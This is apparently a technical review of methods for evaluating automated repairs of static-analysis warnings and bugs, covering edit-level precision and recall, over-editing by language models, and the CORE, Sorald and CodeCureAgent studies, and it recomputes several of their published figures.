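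Longer files make the problem worse. Abtahi and Azim show a keyboard-access warning on line 409 of a file. A revision that changed only that line, and made it refer to a missing function, would still have an F1 of at least 99.8%.

Language models sometimes rewrite code they weren't asked to change. An average F1 of 98.4% makes it unlikely that the model rewrote most files wholesale, but the model could still have made a small, harmful edit in every file.

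Gruzinov and colleagues measured how well a revision's similarity to a correct solution predicts whether it works. They collected 26,568 revisions of small buggy programs from nine models and ran each program's tests. Passing the tests had a correlation of about 0.51 with a standard similarity score based on edit distance (the number of single-character changes between two texts), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. To imitate a longer file, they then added the same 2,000 to 3,000 random characters to the start of the original, the solution and the revision, and the correlation fell to about 0.40. Similarity to the right answer is therefore a mediocre guide to whether code works, and it gets worse as the unchanged part of the file grows. Similarity to the faulty original should be an even poorer guide.

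### Sorting files for review

Line similarity is useful for deciding which files a person should look at first, which is close to why Abtahi and Azim built their comparison tool. A person should review a file that keeps only 40% of its lines, whatever warnings it had.

The wording of their prompt could cause this. Abtahi and Azim wanted complete files back, but their printed template ends with "Only corrected code sections will be provided." A model that followed this literally would return a fragment. The re-scan might then find very few warnings because most of the code would be gone, but the sharp drop in line similarity would reveal the problem.

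In the WALL paper, Abtahi and Azim propose that only files with unsatisfactory metrics need human inspection. That would miss a one-line mistake in a long file, as well as files that the model returned unchanged, which score 100% and still have all their warnings. It is safer to review the most heavily changed files first, list the unchanged ones as unrepaired, and check the rest by other means, such as building the project and running tests.

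Small edits are still useful because they are easier for a person to review. Shirafuji and colleagues reward them with a sound method that generates 100 candidate repairs, runs hidden tests on each, and then picks the working candidate closest to the user's program. They label edit distance as such and report it alongside the share of programs repaired. *Code Refactoring with LLM* (2025), which evaluates models at restructuring code, likewise calls its comparison of original and revised code "Similarity".

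Two of Shirafuji and colleagues' baselines show why a reader needs both the repair rate and the edit distance. Copying the incorrect program unchanged gives an edit distance of 0 but repairs nothing. Looking up the most similar correct program written by someone else always gives working code, but the average edit distance is 37.50, compared with 10.76 for the users' own corrections.

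## Precision and recall measured against known fixes: the Precise Debugging Benchmark

If an evaluator knows the correct fix in advance, precision can measure whether a model changed the right lines, not just how many it changed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, published in April 2026 and later revised) gets its known fixes by adding bugs to working programs. It does not use a static analyser. The model receives a task description, a buggy program and an instruction to make minimal edits, and returns a corrected program.

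### Adding bugs with known fixes

The programs are in Python and come with tests. Most are from BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve calling software libraries, and LiveCodeBench, which collects programming-contest problems. For the main set, Zhu, Chai and colleagues asked GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to create a realistic bug by adding, deleting or changing one line, so the known fix is to undo that edit. They kept a bug only if it made the program fail its tests, and combined up to four bugs in one program.

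The scoring relies on bugs that are atomic and independent. A bug is atomic if the smallest change that fixes it is one unbroken run of lines. One-line bugs are always atomic. For longer bugs, Zhu, Chai and colleagues try undoing every part of the bug, and discard the bug if a partial fix passes the tests.

Bugs are independent if fixing one does not change which edits the others need. Zhu, Chai and colleagues make independence more likely by keeping one-line bugs at least three lines apart. Bugs that far apart can still interact, since a wrong value at the top of a function can affect its last line, but they found few that did.

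### Scoring one bug at a time

A revision can contain correct, useless and harmful edits at once, and a single test run on the whole program cannot distinguish them. The benchmark's script therefore tests one bug at a time. It looks for the model's edits that correspond to the bug's known fix, then builds a copy of the program with those edits and the known fixes for every other bug. If the copy passes the tests, the bug counts as repaired.

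Suppose the program has k bugs and the model edited n lines. Let rᵢ be 1 if the model repaired bug i and 0 if it did not, and let cᵢ be the number of edited lines that the model gets credit for on that bug. Then:

- edit-level precision = (r₁c₁ + … + rₖcₖ) / n
- bug-level recall = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

In the strict version, cᵢ is the length of the known fix. That would penalise a sensible three-line repair of a one-line bug, so the published scores include a tolerance, ε. The script searches the model's edits for the smallest run of lines that still repairs the bug, and gives credit for that many lines, up to the length of the known fix plus ε. Zhu, Chai and colleagues use a tolerance of 2 for one-line bugs, so a model can get credit for at most three lines per bug, and only if its repair needs them.

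### Two bugs and five revisions

The function below has two one-line bugs, each in a different branch.

```python
def shipping(weight, express):
    if express:
        base = 20
        rate = 3
        return base - rate * weight    # bug: should add
    base = 5
    rate = 1
    if weight > 10:
        rate = 2
    return base * rate * weight        # bug: should add to base
```

| Revision | Lines edited | Precision (strict) | Recall | Tests |
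|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects both return lines | 2 | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| Rewrites ten lines and fixes both bugs | 10 | 20% | 100% | Pass |
| Corrects only the express line | 1 | 100% | 50% | Fail |
| Corrects both, and changes `> 10` to `>= 10` | 3 | 67% | 100% | Fail |
| Changes nothing | 0 | Undefined | 0% | Fail |

For the single edit, the script first makes a copy with the model's new express line and the known fix for the last line. This copy passes, so the express bug counts as repaired. The copy for the other bug still contains the faulty last line, so it fails.

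With a tolerance of 2, the ten-line rewrite scores between 20% and 60%, depending on how many of the new lines are necessary for the repairs. The tolerance is generous for short programs, because crediting six lines covers a large share of a ten-line rewrite.

In the fourth revision, the model fixes both original bugs but adds one of its own, so it has perfect recall and still fails the tests. The untouched program in the last row has a recall of zero, so these measures, unlike line similarity, don't reward a model for doing nothing.

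### Similar test results, very different edits

The main set has 5,751 programs with one-line bugs. A harder set has 484 programs with longer bugs, some in whole repositories, and uses a tolerance of 1. Zhu, Chai and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write the bugs for the harder set, partly because the newest models might have seen the main set in training.

| Set | Model | Precision | Recall | Tests passed |
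|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Main | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Main | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| Main | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Main | GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| Harder | Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8% | 83.4% | 75.8% |
| Harder | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 85.6% | 85.1% |
| Harder | GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
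| Harder | GPT-5.1-Codex | 37.1% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex differ by 0.4 percentage points in tests passed but by 32 points in precision. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed the tests most often on the main set but had the second-lowest precision of the nine models compared. A more precise model is not necessarily better overall, since Claude Opus 4.7 edited more precisely than GPT-5.5 but left more programs failing.

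The size of these gaps depends on which programs are included. Zhu, Chai and colleagues began with 7,591 programs and removed 1,840 on which at least seven of the nine models had perfect scores. On the full collection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 78.1% and GPT-5.1-Codex 50.3%, a gap of 28 points. The models ranked in the same order on the full and reduced collections.

The benchmark understates recall for models that rewrite a lot. A program that passes every test has no bug left that the tests can detect, so average recall should never be below the share of programs that pass. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, it is 7.8 points below. The script evidently fails to match some working repairs to the bugs they fix. Those repairs also get no credit in the precision formula, so part of these models' low precision comes from failed matches rather than needless edits.

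On 500 programs, Zhu, Chai and colleagues gave models up to three more tries, showing them either their failed attempts alone or the tests and error messages as well. Recall and the share of programs passing rose, but precision mostly stayed level or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest precision of the agentic systems, at only about 50%.

### Where the precision goes

Zhu, Chai and colleagues inspected 240 imperfect revisions by hand. Most of those that passed the tests had full recall and lost only precision, for these reasons:

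| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Changes to code that was already correct | 66.8% |
| A correct fix that was longer than necessary | 13.7% |
| Redundant checks, such as a guard against a missing value | 9.8% |
| A complete rewrite | 7.8% |
| A repair of a real bug that the original program already had | 1.9% |

The last group shows that perfect precision isn't always desirable, because a model loses points for repairing a real bug that wasn't inserted on purpose.

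Of the passing revisions with an imperfect score, 16.5% had imperfect recall. In 70% of these, the repair worked but the script could not match it. Another 20% contained a different fix that was just as small as the known one, and in the remaining 10% the bugs had interacted.

Among revisions that failed the tests, the most common type (39.2%) repaired all the original bugs but introduced new ones. A developer who saw only the test result could not tell these revisions from ones that repaired nothing.

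Experienced Python programmers rated how targeted the revisions were, and their ratings agreed reasonably well with precision (a correlation of 0.72). The tests also seem dependable. Zhu, Chai and colleagues submitted 216 passing revisions of contest programs to LeetCode's official judge, which runs more tests, and the judge rejected four.

### Over-editing

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) call a repair over-edited if it works but changes more code than the minimal fix requires. In one example, changing one line is enough to pass all five tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 to check the input, convert data types and resample a curve.

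One study added one or two small bugs to each of 400 BigCodeBench programs and measured how much more a model changed than the known fix did. It counted edits in tokens (names, operators and punctuation marks), so a long variable name counts no more than a short one. It scored edit size only for repairs that passed the tests, so a model could not score well by leaving a broken program unchanged. GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, repaired 82.3% of the programs, but its excess edits were more than four times those of Claude Opus 4.7.

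How much models over-edit depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Zhu, Lim and Kan asked models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", average excess fell by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on a scale where 1 is roughly a complete replacement, and the share of programs repaired rose by 2.3 points. Zhu, Chai and colleagues found that without the instruction to make minimal edits, the precision of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 40 points and that of GPT-5.1-Codex fell below 20%. An evaluation of over-editing therefore has to state what the prompt asked for.

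Zhu, Lim and Kan audited 100 working repairs with high excess and judged the extra edits unnecessary in 82.3% of the clear cases. The remaining clear cases were valid alternative fixes.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) measure over-editing without a known fix. They undo one block of a successful patch at a time and rerun the task's tests. If the tests still pass, they count the block as unneeded. They applied this method to 18 newer models working as agents in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, on real repository tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

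The typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had, but 61% of the additional edits were to test files, which a reviewer may well want, and another 13% were to documentation. On average, only 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded. Most of the unneeded blocks changed what the program does, for example by raising an error on unusual input, so a reviewer cannot safely skip them.

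The result depends on the strength of the tests. Judged by the task's tests alone, 88.7% of the agents' code was necessary, compared with 86.4% of the developers' code. When Goel and colleagues added checks that compared how the program behaved with and without each block, the agents' share was 4.5 points lower than the developers'. Ordinary tests miss much of what developers' code is for, so a block that can be removed without failing a test may still have a purpose.

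Removing excess code afterward is difficult for the same reason. Models that had to justify each part of their own patch found only 35.5% of the unneeded code. Automatic removal, checked against the agent's own tests and the repository's tests, found 67.3%, but about one in nine of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task.

### Precision and recall for whole patches

Edit-level precision concerns the lines inside a revision. Patch-level precision is the share of proposed patches that are correct, which matters to a team deciding whether to let a tool open pull requests. Patch-level recall is the share of all warnings or bugs that receive a correct patch.

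With C correct patches among P proposed, for W warnings:

- precision = C / P
- recall = C / W
- F1 = 2C / (P + W)

In the earlier example, a tool produces 60 patches for 100 warnings and 45 of the patches are correct, so F1 is 56%. If the tool withholds ten patches, eight of them wrong, precision rises from 75% to 86%, recall falls from 45% to 43%, and F1 rises to 57%. Withholding patches never raises recall, because recall counts a wrong patch the same as a missing one.

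F1 gives less credit for withholding patches than a reviewer might like. If five of the ten withheld patches are correct, precision still rises, to 80%, but F1 drops to 53%. Under the F1 formula, withholding a patch raises F1 only if the patch's chance of being correct is less than half the current F1, which here means less than 28%. A team that finds bad patches time-consuming to review should set a minimum precision and then compare recall.

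Researchers used these measures for program repair long before language models could do it. In *Precise Condition Synthesis for Program Repair*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2016) wanted a tool whose patches developers could trust. They cite an analysis of GenProg, a well-known repair tool, which found that it produced patches that passed the tests for 55 bugs but correct patches for only two, a precision of 4%. Xiong and colleagues argued that a tool should rank its candidate patches by how likely they are to be correct, and report failure when even the best is doubtful.

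Their own tool, ACS, repairs programs by adding or changing conditions. On 224 bugs in four Java projects, it proposed 23 patches, of which 17 were correct, for a precision of 73.9% and a recall of 7.6%. Two earlier tools, jGenProg and Nopol, proposed 27 and 35 patches for the same projects, with five correct in each case. Xiong and colleagues counted 18 bugs whose known fix had a form that ACS could produce. Measured against those 18 alone, the same 17 patches would give a recall of 94.4%.

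Engineers at Google have applied the idea to a repair agent. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) describes early work on letting the agent skip bugs it is unlikely to fix, by analogy with classifiers that may decline to answer. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, then tested two filters on 174 bugs reported by Google's staff. One model read the bug report and predicted whether an attempt would succeed, and another judged the patch after the attempt. Without filters, 11% of attempts passed a hidden test for the bug. With both filters at a strict setting, 53% of the remaining patches passed, but fewer bugs got a patch.

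Abstaining matters even more for static-analysis warnings, because a false positive often needs no patch. If recall were calculated over all the Tencent warnings, a tool that repaired every real fault and left the rest alone would score only 24%. Recall should be calculated over the warnings that need a fix, and the false positives that the tool correctly left unchanged should be counted separately.

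### What carries over to static-analysis warnings

Patch-level precision and recall are easy to apply to static-analysis repairs if there is a sound test of correctness, but edit-level precision is harder to apply because its formula relies on a single known, compact fix.

Many warnings have more than one good fix. A developer can resolve an unused private field warning by deleting the field or by writing the code that was supposed to use it, and only someone who knows the project can say which is right. A benchmark that stores only one of these fixes would count the other as a failure, as already happens with some of the injected bugs.

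Other warnings need wide edits. The fix for a public field can span many files, so the warning would not count as atomic. An overly complex method may have no recognisable minimal repair. Zhu, Lim and Kan exclude such restructuring from their study because the task's purpose is a broad rewrite.

The most basic obstacle to applying the Precise Debugging Benchmark to static-analysis warnings is that every injected bug must make a test fail. Most code smells, the largest category of SonarQube warnings, don't change a program's results, so the benchmark's procedure would discard them. Some of the injected bugs, such as reused default values and variables that hide Python's built-in names, are also problems that analysers look for. But many are logic errors that no general rule would catch.

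Zhu, Chai and colleagues offer some evidence that their bugs are realistic. Experts who saw 100 of them mixed with 100 from another collection, DebugBench, identified the source of each with 55% accuracy, about as well as chance. However, the researchers describe DebugBench as synthetic, so the experts may have been comparing two kinds of artificial bug.

Goel and colleagues' method looks easier to adapt because it accepts any valid fix. An evaluator could undo each block of a repair, scan the code again and rerun the tests. If the warning does not return and the tests still pass, the block was probably unnecessary. The evaluator would first have to reject suppressions, such as comments that silence a warning. Undoing such a comment brings the warning back, so the comment would count as a needed edit and score 100%.

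## CORE and Sorald: passing the analyser, satisfying a reviewer and causing new faults

If there is no known fix to compare a revision with, an evaluator can ask people to judge it. Wadhwa, Pradhan and colleagues did this in *Frustrated with Code Quality Issues?* (2023) for CORE, a tool they built at Microsoft Research from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their conference version, *CORE* (2024), has the same headline figures. Both models are old, so CORE's success rates are now of historical interest. The study is still useful because it reports how many revisions passed the analyser and how many of the same revisions a reviewer accepted.

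### How CORE worked

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the proposer, received the code, the location of each warning, and the rule's documentation, including its repair advice. It returned ten revisions per file. A script discarded duplicates and revisions with syntax errors, re-scanned the rest, and kept those with no warnings from that rule. GPT-4, the ranker, then scored the changes in each remaining revision from 0 (strong reject) to 3 (strong accept).

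The ranker was meant to catch changes the analyser could not detect. In one example, the Python class `PersistentDict` adds a filename to the built-in dictionary but inherits an equality test that ignores it. The repair is to write a new equality test. A revision that does this but also needlessly rewrites another method passes the re-scan, though a developer would probably reject it. The ranker's instructions allow harmless side edits, such as deleting a comment. They require a low score for renaming a variable, adding a print statement or speeding up a computation, even if the rest of the revision is correct.

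Wadhwa and colleagues tested CORE on 765 Python files with 1,993 warnings from 52 CodeQL rules and 483 Java files with 999 warnings from ten SonarQube rules. At least one revision passed the analyser for 624 of the Python files (81.6%) and 397 of the Java files (82.2%). The ranker rejected every revision of 41 of those Python files and 26 of those Java files, lowering the rates to 76.2% and 76.8%.

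### One success in ten attempts

A file counted as repaired if any of its ten revisions removed all its warnings from the rule. This makes the rate much higher than the chance of success on a single attempt. If a model has a 20% chance of repairing a file on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

CORE's attempts at a file were not independent, because some files are harder than others, but making several attempts still had a large effect. The user study covered 520 of the Python files, for which CORE requested 5,200 revisions, an average of ten per file. Of the requested revisions, 2,397 distinct ones (46%) passed, and 453 files (87%) had at least one that passed. The rate for a single attempt was probably somewhat higher than 46%, because the script counted identical revisions only once.

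This way of scoring is fair for the analyser check, because a script can run the analyser on all ten revisions and keep one that passes. A team using CORE would therefore get a passing revision for about 82% of its files, using ten requests per file. A script cannot pick out the revision that a reviewer will accept, but Wadhwa and colleagues still counted a file as accepted if a reviewer accepted any of its revisions, whether or not the ranker had put that one first. A developer who reads only one revision per file should expect a lower acceptance rate.

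One of the ten requests used a temperature of 0, at which the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. Wadhwa and colleagues do not report the success rate of that answer alone, which would have been the natural figure to compare with a tool that makes one attempt.

### What the reviewers accepted

Fifteen Python developers, each with one to three years of experience, judged all 2,397 passing revisions. The percentages below are shares of the 520 files, ten for each rule.

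| Stage | Files with a revision left | Files with an accepted revision | Revisions accepted | Revisions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After CodeQL | 453 (87.1%) | 320 (61.5%) | 1,076 | 1,321 |
| After the ranker | 427 (82.1%) | 308 (59.2%) | 1,004 | 980 |
| Strong accepts only | 410 (78.8%) | 298 (57.3%) | 921 | 835 |

Of the files, 87% passed the analyser, but only 62% had a revision that also satisfied a reviewer. The reviewers rejected 55% of the individual revisions that passed CodeQL.

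The ranker removed 341 of the 1,321 bad revisions (25.8%) and 72 of the 1,076 good ones (6.7%). Its recall for good revisions was 93% and its precision was 51%, compared with a precision of 45% if every revision had been kept. A developer reviewing CORE's final proposals would still have rejected about half of them. Keeping only the strong accepts would have removed 37% of the bad revisions and 14% of the good ones, for a precision of 52%.

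A rejected revision may still have worked. The reviewers used nearly the same instructions as the ranker, so they had to reject working code that contained an unrelated edit, as well as anything they were unsure about. For example, one CodeQL rule flags `import *`, which imports every name from a module, and the repair is to list the names the file needs. Reviewers found it hard to tell whether such a list was complete. But nobody ran tests, so some accepted revisions may not work. Only one developer labelled each revision, although one of the paper's authors then checked the labels.

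What reviewers are asked also matters. Nunes and colleagues asked 45 students whether the original method or a model's repair was more readable. They report that 68.63% of participants preferred the repairs, but this is probably a share of repairs, because it matches 35 of the 51 repairs shown and no whole number of 45 people gives that percentage. All 51 had already passed the build, the tests and the re-scan, so the result does not measure how often a model's raw output would satisfy a reader.

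### Sorald: one template per rule

Wadhwa and colleagues compared CORE with Sorald, which does not use a language model. Etemadi, Harrand and colleagues (2021), in *Sorald*, wrote a fixed template for each of ten SonarQube bug rules. Sorald parses the program into a syntax tree, changes the part that the warning points to, and turns the tree back into code. One rule concerns starting a thread in Java:

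```java
Thread t = new Thread(task);
t.run();       // warning: runs the task in the current thread
t.start();     // repaired: runs it in a new thread
```

Sorald does not repair a warning if its template does not apply. For example, it can repair a `toString()` method that returns null by making it return an empty string. It skips a `clone()` method that returns null, because no template can specify what the copy should contain.

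Etemadi and colleagues define a repair as a change after which the analyser no longer reports the warning and the code still does what its developer intended. They count repairs as the net reduction in warnings, which covers only the first condition, and they ran the projects' tests separately. Sorald repaired 852 warnings across 161 open-source Java projects, but the success rate depends on what this number is divided by.

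| Denominator | Warnings | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that Sorald attempted | 1,307 | 65% |
| All warnings from its ten rules | 1,759 | 48% |
| All warnings from the 97 bug rules that templates could repair at least partly | 4,928 | 17% |
| All bug warnings in the projects | 14,842 | 6% |

If a patch counts as correct when the warning disappears, the first two rows are roughly Sorald's patch-level precision and recall. The rule that programs should close files and other resources lowers both figures. It accounted for 782 of the 1,759 warnings, and Sorald repaired only 34 of those 782, but it repaired 84% of the warnings from the other nine rules.

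Etemadi and colleagues report that the developers' own tests failed in only 7 of 1,610 cases, or 0.4%. Each case pairs one of 161 projects with one of ten rules, but most projects did not break most of the rules. Two of the rules had only three warnings between them in the dataset but accounted for 322 cases. Judging by the number of warnings for each rule, Sorald can have attempted a repair in at most 683 cases, so the tests failed in at least 1% of the cases where it attempted one.

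That is still low, and not every failure came from an error by Sorald. In two of the seven cases, the test was wrong because it expected the result of the bug Sorald had repaired. In four others, the developers had broken the rule on purpose, for instance by dividing by a whole number to round down. In the last case, Sorald had deleted the code that used an unclosed resource.

Developers merged 17 of the 29 pull requests that Etemadi and colleagues submitted. They declined ten, and the other two were still open when the paper was written. In three of the declined requests, Sorald had removed a false-positive warning about arithmetic overflow in expressions such as `24 * 60 * 60`, which equals 86,400 and cannot overflow.

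### CORE against Sorald

Wadhwa and colleagues took their 483 Java files from 151 of the projects in the Sorald study. They report that CORE repaired 371 files (76.8%) and Sorald 378 (78.3%), while CORE left 270 warnings and Sorald left 371.

CORE's two figures come from different stages. The 371 files are those left after the ranker had rejected some, but the 270 warnings are the count before the ranker. Keeping the stages apart gives this comparison:

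| | Files repaired | Warnings left |
|---|---|---|
| CORE, before the ranker | 397 (82.2%) | 270 |
| CORE, after the ranker | 371 (76.8%) | At least 296 |
| Sorald | 378 (78.3%) | 371 |

The second row has at least 296 warnings because the ranker rejected every revision for 26 more files, each with at least one warning. If these files had the average number of warnings, about two, CORE left about 324 warnings in total. It would then still have removed more warnings than Sorald, but by a smaller margin than the published one.

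CORE also had ten attempts per file, while Sorald had one, and no reviewer looked at the Java revisions. If the reviewers' judgements of the Python files also apply to Java, many of the 371 files had no revision that a person would accept. Etemadi and colleagues had chosen only projects that compiled and passed their own tests, so Wadhwa and colleagues could have run those tests on both tools' output, but they report only the re-scan and the ranker's scores. The comparison therefore shows only that the tools were about equally good at removing warnings from these ten rules. Joos and colleagues later ran both tools as baselines for CodeCureAgent, with stricter checks.

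CORE's clearer advantage was that it took less effort to set up. Etemadi and colleagues estimated that Sorald took more than two years of full-time work. Wadhwa and colleagues adapted CORE from Python and CodeQL to Java and SonarQube in less than a week, changing fewer than 100 lines of code. However, they used the Sorald team's descriptions of the ten rules and their repairs.

### The 2025 re-evaluation of Sorald

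Sorald later grew to cover 30 rules, including some for code smells. In *On the need to perform comprehensive evaluations of automated program repair benchmarks*, Liyanage, Licorish and colleagues (2025) ran it on Java snippets from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of 8,010 snippets, 7,828 compiled and 2,393 broke at least one rule, with 3,529 warnings in total. Sorald removed 3,423 of these, or 97%.

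This is far above the 48% in the original study, mainly because the warnings were different. Almost half of them (1,684) came from a rule that a class containing only static methods should not have a public constructor, since nobody needs to create objects of such a class. Sorald adds an empty private constructor, which nearly always removes the warning. The rule on unclosed resources, which caused most of the failures in 2021, produced only 46 warnings.

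The 97% is probably also too high. Liyanage and colleagues counted a warning as repaired if the re-scan found no warning from the same rule at the same lines of the same file. They note that Sorald often reformats files, which shifts the lines and makes untouched warnings look repaired.

To find new faults, the researchers scanned the snippets before and after revision with 673 SonarQube rules. A script counted a warning in the revised file as a new fault only if the exact code it pointed to was absent from the original file and the original scan had no warning from the same rule at those lines. The script found 2,120 new faults, of which 32 were bugs, 2,088 were code smells and none were vulnerabilities.

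Two people then checked a sample of 326 of the 2,120 apparent new faults by hand and confirmed 250 (77%). If the sample is representative, Sorald introduced about 1,600 new faults, nearly one for every two warnings it removed.

Many of the new faults are trivial. The confirmed cases came from 21 rules, five of which concern layout, such as the position of braces and the length of lines. One rule requires every opening brace to be at the start of a line, which is not where most Java programmers put it. Other faults are more interesting because the repair for one rule directly breaks another. Sorald satisfies a rule about number types by appending `f` to a number, which makes Java calculate with lower precision. This breaks another SonarQube rule, which is one of the 30 that Sorald is supposed to repair. For a different rule, Sorald adds the version number `1L` to certain classes, which triggers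 a rule against declaring that number blindly.

A re-scan limited to the 30 original rules would have missed most of these faults. But the count depends just as much on which extra rules the evaluator turns on, so the figure of 2,120 new faults means little unless it is reported with the 673 rules.

### What the 24% test failure rate measures

The snippets came without tests, so Liyanage and colleagues generated some with EvoSuite, a tool that runs a program and records its behaviour as tests. They kept the 8,212 tests that passed on the original code and ran them on Sorald's output, where 1,962 (23.9%) failed.

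| Cause of failure | Tests | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| The test could not access something private, mostly a constructor | 1,694 | 20.6% |
| The revised code did not compile | 189 | 2.3% |
| A result or exception had changed | 78 | 0.9% |
| A simulation error in the test run | 1 | 0.0% |

Most of the failures come from the private constructors. The rule is meant to prevent people from creating objects of the class, so a generated test that creates one stops working once the constructor is private. The repair is harmless in a project where no code creates these objects. Without the constructor failures, the rate would be 3.3%.

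Some of the changed results may also be intended. In 59 of the 78 cases, the test failed because an error, often a null pointer exception, no longer occurred. One of the 30 rules is to write `"paid".equals(status)` instead of `status.equals("paid")`, because the second form crashes when `status` is null. A test generated from the original code treats that crash as correct behaviour, so it fails when the crash no longer happens.

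Sorald left 61 files that did not compile. In some, it had deleted a variable's declaration but not every line that used the variable, and in others it had made a variable constant although the program changed it later. Liyanage and colleagues also found that Sorald had sometimes removed all the code from a file, which would count as a complete success if judged by a re-scan alone.

The 24% is not comparable with the 0.4% from 2021. One rate is a share of individual tests, while the other is a share of project-rule combinations, so a hundred failed tests in one project count only once. The rules and the kinds of test also differ. Developers write tests for the behaviour they want, while EvoSuite generates tests that record whatever the code does.

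### Whether snippets are a fair test

Stack Overflow snippets are a poor sample of the code that teams check with SonarQube. Many are short demonstrations, which helps explain why one rule about static methods produced almost half of the warnings. Liyanage and colleagues acknowledge that the snippets are noisy and do not represent well-structured projects.

This could bias the results in either direction. Short demonstrations contain unused variables and unusual structures that a maintained project would have cleaned up, and these may have led Sorald to make more bad edits than usual. But snippets are also tested without the code that would use them. If Sorald makes a constructor private and 20 other files depend on it, the project no longer builds, and a test on a single snippet cannot detect this.

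The snippets are a reasonable test of whether a tool damages previously unseen code, and developers do copy such code into their projects. But they are a weak basis for predicting how often Sorald would break a real project. The original study's 161 projects are better for that, even though the denominator is inflated.

Language models also cause new faults. When Nunes and colleagues prompted the models without worked examples, Copilot Chat fixed about 32% of the warnings and Llama 3.1 about 30%, and both introduced new maintainability warnings in some methods. With worked examples, Llama introduced none, but this count excludes revisions that failed to compile or failed a test.

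### Removed, remaining and added

Reporting removed, remaining and new warnings separately can avoid much of this confusion. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues did this for four open models in *Helping LLMs Improve Code Generation Using Feedback from Testing and Static Analysis* (2024), and the journal version (2026) has the same counts. They had the models write short C programs and scanned 356 of them with Infer, Meta's static analyser. Infer reported 44 vulnerabilities, such as the use of a null pointer or memory that the program never frees. Each model then tried to repair all 44, including those in programs written by other models, with up to six rounds of repair and re-scanning.

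| Model | Removed | Remaining | Added | Removed, as published | Removed, of all 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 24 | 14 | 1 | 63% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 15 | 2 | 66% | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39 | 5 | 0 | 89% | 89% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 39 | 5 | 0 | 89% | 89% |
| Total | 131 | 39 | 3 | 77% | 74% |

The published total of 77% is 131 out of 170, but four models with 44 vulnerabilities each should make 176. The missing six were in programs that no longer compiled after Gemma had revised them, so Infer could not scan them. Excluding them raises Gemma's rate by eight points. Using a net reduction would raise it further, because those six would count as repaired.

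Dolcetti and colleagues also inspected the warnings by hand, and their results suggest that the re-scan was too strict. They judged 38 of the 39 remaining warnings, and all three new ones, to be false positives. Only five of the original 44 warnings were false positives, so across the four models these could account for at most 20 of the 38. At least 18 must have started as real faults. Most likely the models had repaired them in a way that Infer did not detect, although the inspectors may have applied a different standard the second time.

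If the inspection is right, almost no real vulnerabilities remained in the programs that still compiled, and the models' true repair rate was higher than 77%. But Dolcetti and colleagues do not report a similar inspection of the 131 removed warnings. Each programming task came with three unit tests, which they used to score other repairs, but they judged these with Infer alone. A model that removed a null-pointer warning by deleting the code that used the pointer would have been counted as successful.

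## CodeCureAgent on 1,000 SonarQube warnings: plausible fixes, correct fixes and suppressions

Joos and colleagues published CodeCureAgent in September 2025 and later revised it. Its changes have to pass builds and tests, which the comparison of CORE with Sorald left out. CodeCureAgent is an agent, so the model chooses its own next step, such as searching the code or proposing an edit. For each warning, it first decides whether the code needs fixing, then changes the code if it does or silences the warning if it doesn't. Joos and colleagues count both outcomes as fixes, which affects nearly every number in their evaluation.

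CodeCureAgent runs on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, so it would probably do better with a current model.

### Deciding whether a warning is real

The agent's classifier can read the rule's documentation, open files and look up where the project uses a method or field. It must decide whether the analyser raised the warning correctly, whether the developer might have broken the rule on purpose, and whether someone can fix the warning without breaking working code.

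"False positive" therefore covers more than the analyser's mistakes. In the project Amidst, a method called `compareNewerIsGreater` passes its two arguments in reverse order to `compareNewerIsLower`. SonarQube's warning about swapped arguments is accurate, but the method swaps them to reverse the comparison. The agent looked up the uses of both methods and silenced the warning. The third question is riskier, since a model could label a real warning false merely because the repair looks difficult.

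The unused-field warning caused by the Lombok library is a clearer false positive:

```java
@Data                        // Lombok generates getEmail() and setEmail()
class Customer {
    private String email;    // warning: unused private field
}
```

Lombok generates `getEmail()`, so other code can call the method even though nobody wrote it. In the SonarSource forum thread *False positive on java:S1165*, Angelo explains that the analyser does not take Lombok's changes to the code into account, so SonarSource has to program exceptions to its rules.

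Deleting the field, as the rule advises, breaks the build if another class calls `getEmail()`. If only a library that converts objects to JSON uses the method, the project still builds, but the email address disappears from the output, and only a test would reveal the loss. The right response is to keep the field and suppress the warning.

Upgrading the analyser may also remove a false positive. In *SonarQube says removed unused private field(lombok)*, a respondent tells a user of version 9.9 that version 10.6 addresses this false positive. The number of warnings an agent should suppress therefore depends partly on the analyser's version.

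### From a patch to a plausible fix

To silence a warning, the agent adds the comment `//NOSONAR`, which hides every warning on that line, or an `@SuppressWarnings` annotation, which hides one rule's warnings throughout a method or class. The agent is prompted to prefer the comment because it covers less code.

Every patch, including a suppression, must then build, pass a re-scan that finds neither the target warning nor a new one, and pass the test suite. If a patch fails, the agent receives the error and can try again. It proposed an average of 1.5 patches for each warning it fixed and 14 for each one it did not fix.

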